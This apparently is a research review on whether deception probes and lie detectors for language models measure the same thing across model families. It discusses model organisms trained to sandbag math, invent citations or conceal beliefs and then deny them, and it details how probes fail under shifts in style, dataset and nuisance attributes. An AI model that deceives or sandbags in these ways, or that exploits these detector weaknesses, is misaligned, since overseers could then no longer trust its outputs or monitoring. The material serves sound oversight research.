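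A survey of seven families of open-weight model organisms, whose parameters anyone can download, found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. For three families, the creators had checked only the models' behavior. In a fourth, Taboo, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, but it could have learned which hints to give without representing the word. The best evidence was for Gender Secret, in which the model assumes that the user is of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. Yet on new tasks, the original version trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time.

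Asking the model doesn't solve this problem, because some models describe themselves less accurately than others. Without any special training, Llama 3.3 70B falsely reported having four hidden behaviors on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

Cooney and colleagues then built 13 organisms of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. The hidden behaviors included inventing citations and deliberately doing badly on math questions asked in English. For each organism, they wrote instructions that described the behavior and told the model to deny it. They collected responses, had GPT-5.5 edit them lightly, and discarded any whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the remaining responses.

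This also trained the reasoning, so a model might have learned to write about a belief without holding it. To check, the researchers tested the gender and math organisms on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is female should translate "I went" into French as "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The math organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. For the other seven organisms, the only evidence of belief is the written reasoning.

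The researchers compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe is the instruction-based probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations as the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer.
- The chain-of-thought judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply and rates its confidence that the model lied.

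They trained the first three separately for every model and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. While rebuilding the Apollo probe, they found that the original code had set its threshold from individual tokens rather than from each response's average. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive role-play responses the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

The prompted-lying test used trivia questions with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. For each model, it included only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so chance is 0.5. Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between accuracy and capability of 0.41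 to 0.71.

This trend doesn't make individual models comparable. Gemma 4 31B tied for the highest score when tested with the Apollo probe (0.95), but for the lowest with the Did-You-Lie probe (0.68). Whether lies seem easy to detect in that model therefore depends on which probe is used, even though both are supposed to detect lying.

On the trained organisms, the three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities did much worse:

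| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the belief. The Apollo probe's threshold was almost useless, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked many lies above honest replies.

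Training caused only part of the drop. When the researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B with the Gender Secret instructions, the Apollo probe was still at chance, so it doesn't carry over to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. All 13 organisms come from two closely related Qwen models, so it is unclear whether verified deceivers built on Llama or Gemma would show the same pattern.

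The method also has a circularity, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only lies that are detectable in some setting, and the test set excludes the rest.

### Can researchers attribute beliefs and intentions to a model at all?

Smith and colleagues doubt that existing examples show strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably doing something similar, without aiming to make them believe anything. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would act differently if they expected the opponent to react differently. Researchers can look for this kind of adjustment in a model by varying the prompt and seeing how its behavior changes.

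A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, so the claim may have been sincere. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent hiding a breach from the president and added stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. Two Gemini models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users, but Gemma 3 27B did not. One model may therefore treat a scenario as fiction when another does not.

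Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior. Researchers can guess an animal's goal, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. This is harder with a language model, because its goals are uncertain, its beliefs shift with the prompt, and in a conversation it can act only by producing text.

Even if models have beliefs, probes may not measure them. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained truth probes on LLaMA 30B that classified scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37 to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53 to 60%. They argue that this problem is hard to remove because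 researchers can train only on statements whose truth they are sure of. Among those statements, "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed" and "easy to verify online". Probes on Llama and Gemma could each learn a different one of these properties.

Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. Some critics argue that a language model merely predicts the next word and so has no notion of truth. They reply that keeping track of the truth may be a good way to predict words, which makes the existence of beliefs an empirical question. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like:

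- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it treats rephrased statements alike and respects logic, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write, so changing it changes the output accordingly.

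All four come in degrees, and researchers can test them on each model separately.

Intent is harder to establish. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, since a coding agent's actions can contradict what it tells the user. For now, they also accept explicit plans to deceive in a model's written reasoning as good evidence, although future models may deceive without writing such plans down. Berger proposes probing for what a model represents its listener as believing, which would let researchers look for attempts to create a false belief even when the model's words are true. Even then, a model that believes its harmful conduct is right may not register as deceptive.

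Another reply is that a detector can be useful without identifying belief or intent. Cooney and colleagues' "weak hope" is that a probe that responds to general misbehavior could still help auditors decide where to look. That is reasonable for monitoring one model, but such probes are much less helpful for comparing two models, because they may be responding to different kinds of misbehavior.

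## How much does a probe depend on the examples used to build it?

Even with correct labels, what a probe measures depends on the instructions, statements and scenarios in its contrasting examples, as Apollo Research's two probes for Llama showed. If these choices affect the probe more than the model does, a difference between a Llama probe and a Gemma probe may have little to do with the two model families.

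### Instructions and facts

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices in building a probe matter. They followed the instruction-based method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, but varied the wording of the two instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens whose activations they used. They then scored the probes on small samples from three deception datasets.

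An analysis of variance splits the spread in the probes' AUROCs into a share for each choice. Suppose one pair of instructions gives AUROCs of 0.90 at one layer and 0.88 at another, while a second pair gives 0.60 and 0.58. Changing the instructions moves the score by 0.30 and changing the layer moves it by 0.02, so the instructions account for more than 99% of the variance. The real results were less extreme, but the instructions still dominated in both models:

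| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. On Gemma they tried only three layers, none of them early, and testing every layer would probably have given layers a larger share. The share for facts is small partly because each statement appears under both instructions, so most of its effect on the activations cancels out.

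Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting Gemma probes on ten datasets. The largest gain came on a part of the MASK honesty benchmark that pressures the model to contradict facts it has learned. The probe built from the original instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. A pair that contrasted telling inconvenient truths with giving the more convenient answer raised it to 0.697. On another dataset, where the original probe already scored 0.984, the best matched pair added only 0.001.

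Averaged over the ten datasets, the original probe scored 0.689 and the best matched probe for each dataset scored 0.797. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each best probe by its score on the test data. When they instead chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On the MASK subset, they chose the same probe in nine of ten random splits, so the gain there is unlikely to be luck.

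One example suggests why the original probe did so badly there. Gemma was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software faults before two crashes. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe built from instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie.

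They conclude that instruction-based probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. The Boeing example fits poorly with that conclusion, because a truthful answer there shows no such intent. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) adds that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes often fire on sarcasm, games where only wrong answers are allowed, and a deceptive line that the model is merely translating. The variance analysis shows that the instructions matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the probe has learned the intention they describe.

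The variance analysis also doesn't show that the same instructions work best in both models. Natarajan and colleagues ran only that analysis on Llama and did not report which instruction pairs worked best there. In the invented example above, a second model could reverse the results, with 0.60 and 0.58 for the first pair and 0.90 and 0.88 for the second. Instructions would again account for more than 99% of the variance, but the best pair for one model would be the worst for the other.

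Other results suggest that the best wording does vary between models. Cooney and colleagues tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data on their own set of models, and median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. They also trained their follow-up probe with three versions of its question, asking whether the model had lied, been honest or given a truthful answer. The question about lying had the best median, at 0.82 against 0.79 for the other two. But the other two did better on some models, including Qwen 3.5 4B, and worse on others, including DeepSeek-V3.2. Using one wording for every family may therefore favor some families, while choosing the best wording for each may mean measuring slightly different things.

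### From one dataset to another

In August 2026, an independent researcher built probes for three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion), all of them small. The examples came from three of Apollo Research's datasets, on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The researcher trained one probe per dataset on each model and tested it on the other two datasets, for a total of 30 tests.

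The probes had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out examples from their own dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested probes for eight behaviors and found a similar weakness. Deception probes lost the most performance when the subject matter of the examples changed.

The role-play probes did worst, ranking the sandbagging responses backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing every score would have given AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing to do that would have required labeled sandbagging examples.

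This agreement could come from the text rather than from Llama and Gemma representing deception in the same way. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all of the responses, and the five small models only read them, so any quirk of the text was the same for every model. Suppose the deceptive replies were longer than the honest ones in the role-play data and shorter in the sandbagging data. A probe that learned to detect length would rank the sandbagging data backwards in every model, even one with no representation of deception.

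The sandbagging data contains a quirk of this kind. Some of its questions come from a general exam and others from a collection about hazardous knowledge, and a question's source alone predicts its label with an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained on this dataset scored at least 0.99 on held-out examples in all five models, including the one with 1 billion parameters. Those models had not sandbagged, and their probes may well have learned to recognize hazardous questions.

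The failures may partly reflect the borrowed text, since a probe trained on a model's own lies might transfer better than one trained on another model's. The experiment also left out Llama-3.3-70B, so it doesn't contradict the good results that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for that model.

But reversed rankings also occur when models write their own lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four parts of the Liars' Bench collection. On the part where the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous, five kinds of probe trained on other lies had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19. The original Liars' Bench study found 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

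Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model's representation of a plain fabrication is the inverse of its representation of a false denial. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned to score well-behaved replies as honest. Such a probe would score this dataset's deceptive replies as more honest than its honest ones, because the deceptive replies resemble the cautious replies that safety training encourages, while the honest ones admit to dangerous knowledge. The Llama and Mistral probes could share this fault whether or not the models represent deception alike, because both models had safety training.

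Agreement between probes would be better evidence of a shared concept if it persisted when the quirks of the examples changed. For instance, researchers could have each model write its own replies, then select replies so that length, topic and caution were unrelated to deception. If the Llama and Gemma probes still agreed about which replies were deceptive, those quirks could not explain the agreement.

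### Averaging and style

A probe's result also depends on which tokens are averaged. The researcher who ran the five-model test later tested whether this explained the reversed rankings. They trained two role-play probes on Llama-3.2-3B, one using whole responses and the other only the last four tokens. They tested both on the original sandbagging responses, then replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer.

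| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed format raised AUROC by 0.207 for the probe that used whole responses and lowered it by 0.192 for the probe that used the last four tokens. Neither version worked well, and the fixed sentence removed the reasoning that had justified calling some responses deceptive, so the experiment doesn't show why the rankings reversed. But researchers who each used only one of these probes would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the fixed format helps.

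This is compatible with Natarajan and colleagues' finding that the choice of tokens explained less than 1% of the variance, because that figure measures only the average effect. If using the last few tokens adds 0.2 on one dataset and subtracts 0.2 on another, the average effect is zero even though the choice matters a lot on each.

Changes in writing style can be just as damaging. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary text, but performance fell sharply when the style changed. A summary of the paper lists eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and slang, and gives average AUROCs of 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one.

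The narrow training set produced the apparent effect of model size in those figures, which could otherwise suggest that larger models hide deception better. When Kumar added examples in several styles to the training data and tested the 4B and 27B probes on styles they had not seen, the average AUROCs rose to between 0.979 and 0.983. The activations had therefore already contained enough information to detect deception. A comparison between families could mislead in the same way if one family's probe handled an unfamiliar style better.

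Kumar also tested whether deception lies along a single direction, using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A probe using only the first component had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model, while probes using five or more recovered the signal. Kumar rejects the single-direction hypothesis because of this result and because probes transferred poorly between kinds of deception, even after allowing for differences in the best layer.

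The first of these arguments is weaker than it seems, because a linear probe on the full activation also uses a single direction, and it scored near-perfectly on ordinary text. The test shows only that the largest source of variation in the activations is not the one that separates honest from deceptive examples. The failure to transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence that no single direction works in every case.

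### Does broader training data help?

Training the probe on examples written in varied styles worked because it stopped the probe from relying on one style. The same approach might work for other quirks of the training examples, and several groups have tried it.

von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes that differ mainly in their training data. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then inserted a true or a false answer after the same character instruction, so that the instruction couldn't give the label away. On Llama 3.3 70B, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction-based probe scored 0.438 and Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe scored 0.328. A probe trained on DolusChat, the largest of the earlier datasets with 129,776 responses, scored 0.901.

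The researchers then built a much simpler training set from statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. Some statements were negated, and some examples included an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the model had to disobey to answer truthfully. A linear probe trained on this set scored 0.976 on the same test. Probes built the same way for Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B had AUROCs of at least 0.900 on both versions of the character test.

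This is some of the best evidence that the same method for building a probe can work in two model families, and it suggests that well-chosen contrasts can matter more than the number of examples. However, the probe detects something narrower than deception, which is whether an answer contradicts what the model says by default. By this standard, a flat-earther character's sincere claim counts as a lie, but a misleading true statement does not.

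A second approach keeps the training data but limits which directions in the model's activations the probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on three other deception datasets. Probes limited to a small, well-chosen set of principal components performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test datasets. So the original examples contained usable directions, but an ordinary probe gave too much weight to other directions that reflected surface features of its dataset.

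The useful components are hard to find without labels from the new dataset. The researchers had a language model look at the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general. Using the components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

The largest attempt is *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organization FAR.AI. They collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups that differ in topic or format, including deception games and misreported tool results. They trained probes on models from three families (Qwen3.5, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3) and tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on a user's task while secretly pursuing another. After each of the agent's actions, they inserted a question, such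 as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, and performance was still improving at 153,000 training examples. On most of the larger models, an average of simple linear probes came within 0.05 of the best design, but on Kimi K3 it scored 0.89 while the best design scored 0.98. The probes also separated false from truthful answers about politically sensitive topics in Chinese models, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest. Those models had learned the falsehoods in training and were not instructed to lie.

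It isn't clear how much of this success came from the variety of the data, because Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the number of training examples but always drew equally from all 28 groups. The follow-up question may also explain much of it. On models with hidden goals, the probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while measuring how likely the model was to admit the lie gave 0.913. Hollinsworth's team, like von Klinski's, targeted known falsehoods and left out statements that are true but misleading.

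Anthropic researchers Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training on a broader range of lies helps, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They elicited lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on the types left out of training. Combining more datasets didn't help.

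How well a detector transferred depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't make pictures out of text also worked when a model deliberately played bad chess, since both involve pretending to be incapable. But detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play. Moustafa and colleagues found something similar with linear probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture. The mixture wasn't the best choice for any of the four test sets.

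Both experiments count against the idea that adding more kinds of lies will reliably produce a general detector, though neither is decisive. Hopkins and colleagues changed the model's own weights instead of training a probe on fixed activations, and about a quarter of their labels changed when another model reviewed them. Moustafa and colleagues used only 1,000 extra examples and ran no significance tests. In the original Liars' Bench study, detectors also often failed on new kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie.

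### One concept or several?

These failures may mean that models have no general representation of deception, only separate ones for concealment, false denial, flattery and so on. Models may also have a general representation, but probes trained on narrow datasets learn something else that happens to predict the label.

Natarajan and colleagues favor the first reading because different instructions worked best on different datasets. But scores from their probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of about 0.85, so all six may measure one signal. The probe for counterfeit evidence was an exception. All of these probes came from the same facts and the same kind of instructions, so some of the agreement may reflect the shared method, as Campbell and Fiske warned.

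The second reading clearly explains some of the failures. Using examples in varied styles fixed Kumar's probes without any change to the models, so the activations must already have contained a usable signal. This reading has less support when the kind of deception changes. The most successful probes were built to find false statements, so models may have a fairly general representation of knowingly saying something false and represent other forms of deception separately.

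A single probe can detect many kinds of deception even if the model has no single representation of deception. Suppose a model stores a number x that is 1 when it states a falsehood and a separate number y that is 1 when it conceals something. Both are 0 when it is honest. A probe trained on both kinds can compute x + y, which gives every deceptive response a score of 1 and every honest one a score of 0. The probe classifies perfectly using one direction, although the model has two representations. If the model stores a third kind of deception only in another number, z, the probe will give it a score of 0, the same as an honest response.

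A better test would leave one kind of deception out of training and vary how many other kinds the training set includes, while keeping the total number of examples fixed. If deception is one concept, the probe's performance on the missing kind should rise as the training set covers more kinds, approaching that of a probe trained on the missing kind. If deception is several concepts, performance should level off well below that, except where the missing kind resembles one in the training set.

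A rise would be more informative than a plateau. If every training example involved an instruction to lie and the missing kind did not, the probe could fail because it had learned to detect instructions. Researchers would therefore need labels they had checked for each model, and examples in which instructions, topic and style were unrelated to deception. The FIBS data is large enough for a first attempt, comparing 3,000 examples from one group with 3,000 from 27 groups.

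This test could also compare Llama and Gemma without matching their activation spaces. If training a probe on examples of concealment helped it detect false denials in Llama but not in Gemma, the two models would probably group forms of deception differently, and a "deception score" would not mean the same thing in both.

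## How can one tell that a probe reads deception and not something that accompanies it?

A probe can rank every deceptive response above every honest one and still measure something besides deception. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with two scores. Let T be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and define N the same way for a nuisance attribute. One score is T and the other is T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1.

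Suppose T is deception, N is whether the response discusses fraud, and α is 0.5.

| Response | T | N | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about fraud | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Lie about the weather | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest answer about fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Honest answer about the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 1.0, because even the second score is at most 0.5 for every honest answer and at least 1 for every lie. But with a threshold of 0.25, the second score flags all honest answers about fraud and no honest answers about the weather. More test data of the same kind would not reveal this difference. Researchers have to change N while holding T fixed and check whether the score changes to find it.

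### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein ran that test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with four pairs of concept and nuisance. None involves deception, but the concepts are easier to label than deception is. In restaurant reviews, the concept was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. In short biographies, the concept was surgeon or nurse and the nuisance was gender. The other two pairs used Amazon reviews, where the concept was negative sentiment and the nuisance was either negation words like "not" or first-person wording.

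Klein built 70 ordinary linear probes for each model and each pair of concept and nuisance, varying the layer and the fitting method. In the main condition, the concept and the nuisance went together in 90% of the training examples. Klein then edited test texts to change only the nuisance, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography, and counted only edits that two language models both accepted. As a placebo, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which barely changed the scores.

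Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score after such an edit, divided by the average gap between the two classes. It would be 0.5 for the second score in the fraud example. A value of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the concept does. The table gives the range among probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best, and the average for the probe a researcher would pick by accuracy alone.

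| Concept and nuisance | Model | Range among equivalent probes | Probe picked by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | Qwen | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Service and food | Gemma | 0.25 to 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Occupation and gender | Qwen | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Occupation and gender | Gemma | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment and negation | Qwen | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment and negation | Gemma | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.04 |
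| Sentiment and first person | Qwen | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Sentiment and first person | Gemma | 0.06 to 0.25 | 0.10 |

The same reviews and procedure gave a "service" probe that was much more sensitive to food in Qwen than in Gemma, although both had AUROCs above 0.96. No constant correction would make the two models comparable, since Gemma's probe was very slightly more sensitive on biographies. I wouldn't read much into the exact gap on restaurant reviews, because it is based on 86 accepted edits and the two models' ranges overlap. The choice of probe within one model can matter as much as the choice of model.

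Accuracy didn't help to pick the better probes. Among the competitive ones, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the pair and model. Checking that a probe responded to the concept didn't help either. On restaurant reviews, every probe close to the best responded strongly to edits that changed the opinion of the service, regardless of how it responded to edits that changed the opinion of the food.

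### Where the nuisance comes from

A simple model that Klein uses for a simulation shows how a probe picks up a nuisance. Suppose each activation is

x = Tu + Nv + noise

where u is the direction in which the concept moves the activation and v is the direction for the nuisance, both of length 1. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which T and N match. Among examples with the concept, a share ρ also have the nuisance, and among those without it, 1 − ρ do. Subtracting the two averages gives the mean-difference direction:

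d = u + (2ρ − 1)v

At ρ = 0.9, d = u + 0.8v. If u and v are perpendicular, the probe's score is then T + 0.8N plus noise, which is Klein's second score with α = 0.8. At ρ = 0.5, the nuisance term is zero, so d = u.

Real probes behaved similarly. When Klein balanced the training data so that ρ was 0.5, the average effect of a nuisance edit fell to within 0.08 of zero for the near-best probes on biographies and both kinds of Amazon review. The correlation in the training set mattered more than any natural link between the attributes. Negation is twice as common in negative Amazon reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. But under the same 90% correlation in training, probes became at least as sensitive to the first person as to negation.

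Balancing worked less well on restaurant reviews, where Qwen's near-best probes still had sensitivities of 0.02 to 0.28. This may be because the service and food directions overlap, with cosines that Klein measured at 0.65 to 0.83. If the concept direction u and the nuisance direction v have a cosine of 0.6, changing the nuisance moves the score by 0.6 even when the probe direction d equals u. Logistic regression mostly avoided this problem by tilting away from the overlap. With mean-difference probes, however, identical and perfectly balanced data could still produce different mixtures of deception and, for example, reluctance in two model families if the two concepts overlap more in one family.

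Klein also tried erasing the nuisance by computing the average difference, within each class, between activations with and without it, removing those directions, and fitting a logistic probe to what was left. With 90% correlation, erasure cut the logistic probe's sensitivity to food from 0.83 to 0.34 in Qwen and from 0.63 to 0.14 in Gemma. Sensitivity to gender fell to 0.07 in both. Accuracy fell only slightly, but some of the nuisance remained, and the two models still differed.

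Many deception datasets are worse than Klein's 90% condition. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to be dishonest and no honest one does, ρ is 1, and there are no mismatched examples to reweight. Researchers have to write new ones. von Klinski and colleagues did so for three nuisances that often accompany honesty:

- Likelihood. The prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewards them, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
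- The character's belief. The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- Compliance. The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

Each of the eight earlier probes they evaluated failed at least one of these tests, while their own probe passed all three. A test in which concept and nuisance always disagree is only useful alongside an ordinary one because, as Klein notes, a score that reversed the nuisance would also do perfectly on it.

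### Detectors that learned which model wrote the text

A detector can pick up which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive, which is a particular problem for work across model families. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of sandbagging on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a passage. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive responses when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest responses came from the same model. They also distinguished between two models' honest responses, which a detector of deception shouldn't do.

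When responses from several models are pooled and some models lie more often than others, a probe can score well by identifying the model instead of detecting deception. Suppose model A lies in 90 of 100 responses and model B in 10 of 100. A detector that flags everything A wrote catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags only 10% of the honest responses. But it can't distinguish lies from honest responses within either model, because it gives all of a model's responses the same score.

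Text contains plenty of information about which model wrote it. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a response. It was right 81% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. It was still right 56% of the time after another model had paraphrased the text and the researchers had removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Using only embeddings of the original text, accuracy was 66%.

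Lin and colleagues' detectors didn't use activations, but I expect pooled activation probes to be even more prone to detecting the model instead of deception. Each family has its own coordinates, so activations probably identify the model more clearly than its prose does. Translating them into a shared space would remove only some of these differences. The obvious precaution is to take equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples from every model and report results for each model separately. Lin and colleagues also recommend comparing honest responses with other honest responses and controlling for whether answers are correct. In their tests of trusted monitoring, in which a trusted model looks for suspicious outputs, the monitor's suspicion correlated with wrong answers at 0.66.

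### Shuffled labels and text-only baselines

Two older checks are cheaper than editing texts, but they answer narrower questions.

A control task tests whether a probe could have learned almost anything from the activations. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the model being probed.

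Deception labels belong to whole responses rather than words, so the usual control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and refit the probe. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, did this many times, each time fitting a probe at every layer and keeping the best AUROC, to measure how well a probe could do by chance. One of their probes on Llama-3.1-8B, with only 26 positive examples, had an AUROC of 0.759 at its best layer, but about 19% of the shuffles did at least as well (p = 0.19).

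High selectivity, meaning that a probe does much better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, does not distinguish a probe that reads deception from one that reads something accompanying it. Shuffling breaks the labels' link both to deception and to whatever accompanies it in the data. If that includes talk about fraud, a probe that detects only such talk would also do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

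Selectivity is also awkward to compare across models because accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialized one. A difference in selectivity between Llama and Gemma could therefore just mean that words are easier to memorize from one model's activations.

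Researchers can test whether a probe needs the activations by comparing its accuracy with that of a text-only baseline, a simple classifier trained on the words of the same examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect harmful prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

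Even if a baseline matches a probe's accuracy, the probe may not rely on the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Wang and colleagues therefore edited harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of the edited prompts as harmful, with an accuracy of 8 to 37%. Accuracy recovered to 83 to 100% when the researchers paraphrased these prompts to remove the phrasing typical of harmful ones.

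The probes made this mistake in all three families. Probes trained with ordinary instructions as the benign data had an accuracy of 24% for a Gemma model, 21% for a Llama model and 26% for a Qwen model on the edited version of one dataset. The agreement came largely from the phrasing of the shared prompts, so it isn't evidence of a shared concept of harmfulness.

Some deception probes beat word-based classifiers. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tries to predict the point at which a model commits to deceiving in its written reasoning. Word-based classifiers performed near chance, while activations carried useful information. Vocabulary alone therefore can't explain the result, but something like hesitation, which a word count would miss, still could.

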